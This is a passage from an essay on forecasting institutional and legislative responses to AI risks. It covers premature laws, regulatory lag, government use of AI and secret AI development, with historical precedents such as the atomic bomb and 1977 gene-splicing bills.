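5. Publish what would show the forecast wrong. One such accident without a law would be weak evidence against the 30%, because it would happen 70% of the time. Ten accidents without a law would happen only 3% of the time if the true figure were 30%, but 60% of the time if it were 5%.

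Writers could test a forecast faster, and without waiting for ten accidents of that kind in one country, by making the same conditional forecast for smaller incidents and for many states and countries.

The branch for the opposite reaction should also allow for laws that come too early. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that new technologies, from the printing press to comic books and ChatGPT, repeatedly provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation. On this account, the yearly chance of action is highest while a technology is new. The laws then become hard to change, because agencies find it slow and legally risky to update them, and large companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The 1996 indecency law fits the first part of this pattern, and Oregon's vaccine law fits the second. But Dickinson is making a case against new technology laws and picks examples where lawmakers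 acted. Dickinson cites more than 150 AI bills from one two-year Congress as evidence of the pressure to legislate, but Congress passed hardly any of them.

### If AI outruns every past lag

Critics may object that the institutional lags seen with nuclear power or the internet are useless for modeling a technology that improves within months. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) write in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* that technical progress is outpacing policy and regulatory cycles, and that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time.

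In the yearly-chance model, institutions can fall behind. In the example, a company that needs only one year to reach a dangerous capability has a 90% chance of facing no new rule before it gets there. Even with a disaster every year, there is a 49% chance that institutions take no action within two years. The model's inputs are easier to challenge. If AI causes several disasters a year, or damage that spreads as fast as the pandemic did, rates of institutional action based on slower technologies will be too low. Elections, court calendars and legislative sessions would still run at their usual pace, so scenario writers should speed up only the processes that respond to events.

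Cibralic and colleagues look to businesses and civil society to make up for some of what governments fail to do. Insurers, large customers and professional bodies can refuse a product without a statute. European supermarkets dropped GM ingredients before ministers stopped approvals, so a scenario should give private refusals a separate timeline from government action.

### If governments use AI too

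Officials could use AI to draft laws, analyse public comments and inspect companies, which might shorten the lags. The gain depends on how much of each lag is work that AI can do. Suppose a law takes 30 months, with six spent on drafting and analysis and 24 on hearings, negotiations and votes. If AI reduced the six months to nothing, the law would still take 24 months, only a fifth less.

The gene-splicing bills of 1977 stalled over whether federal rules should override local ones, and faster drafting would not have settled that dispute. Opponents can also use AI to write objections and file lawsuits, which could lengthen negotiations. Even the Tony Blair Institute, which wants AI to transform government, cautions that old computer systems, scattered data and the need for accountability will limit the pace. Enforcement may speed up more than legislation, since inspectors with AI could check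 many more systems without a new vote.

### If nobody outside knows

A company or government might develop a dangerous AI in secret, leaving the public nothing to react to. The model can represent this by removing the visible disasters, which lowers the yearly chance to 5% and the two-year chance from 19% to 10%. Even these figures may be too high, because an ordinary law is less likely to cover a capability that lawmakers have never heard of.

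The atomic bomb is a precedent for slow institutional response. Most Americans learned of the project in August 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima. Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission a year later, too late to influence how the government built the bomb or first used it.

Secrets can also come out earlier, as in 1977, when the San Francisco researchers' use of an uncertified plasmid became known within months. A scenario can assign a yearly probability to a leak and treat it as a focusing event, as *AI 2027* does with its whistleblower. Large training runs are hard to hide completely because they need buildings, chips and a lot of electricity, so residents may object to a data centre without knowing what the company is doing inside it.

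Secrecy keeps the public from reacting to a danger, but the officials who know about it can still respond. For example, California keeps the incident reports it requires from large developers confidential, so officials could learn of a danger, and act on it or fail to, before any voter had heard of it.
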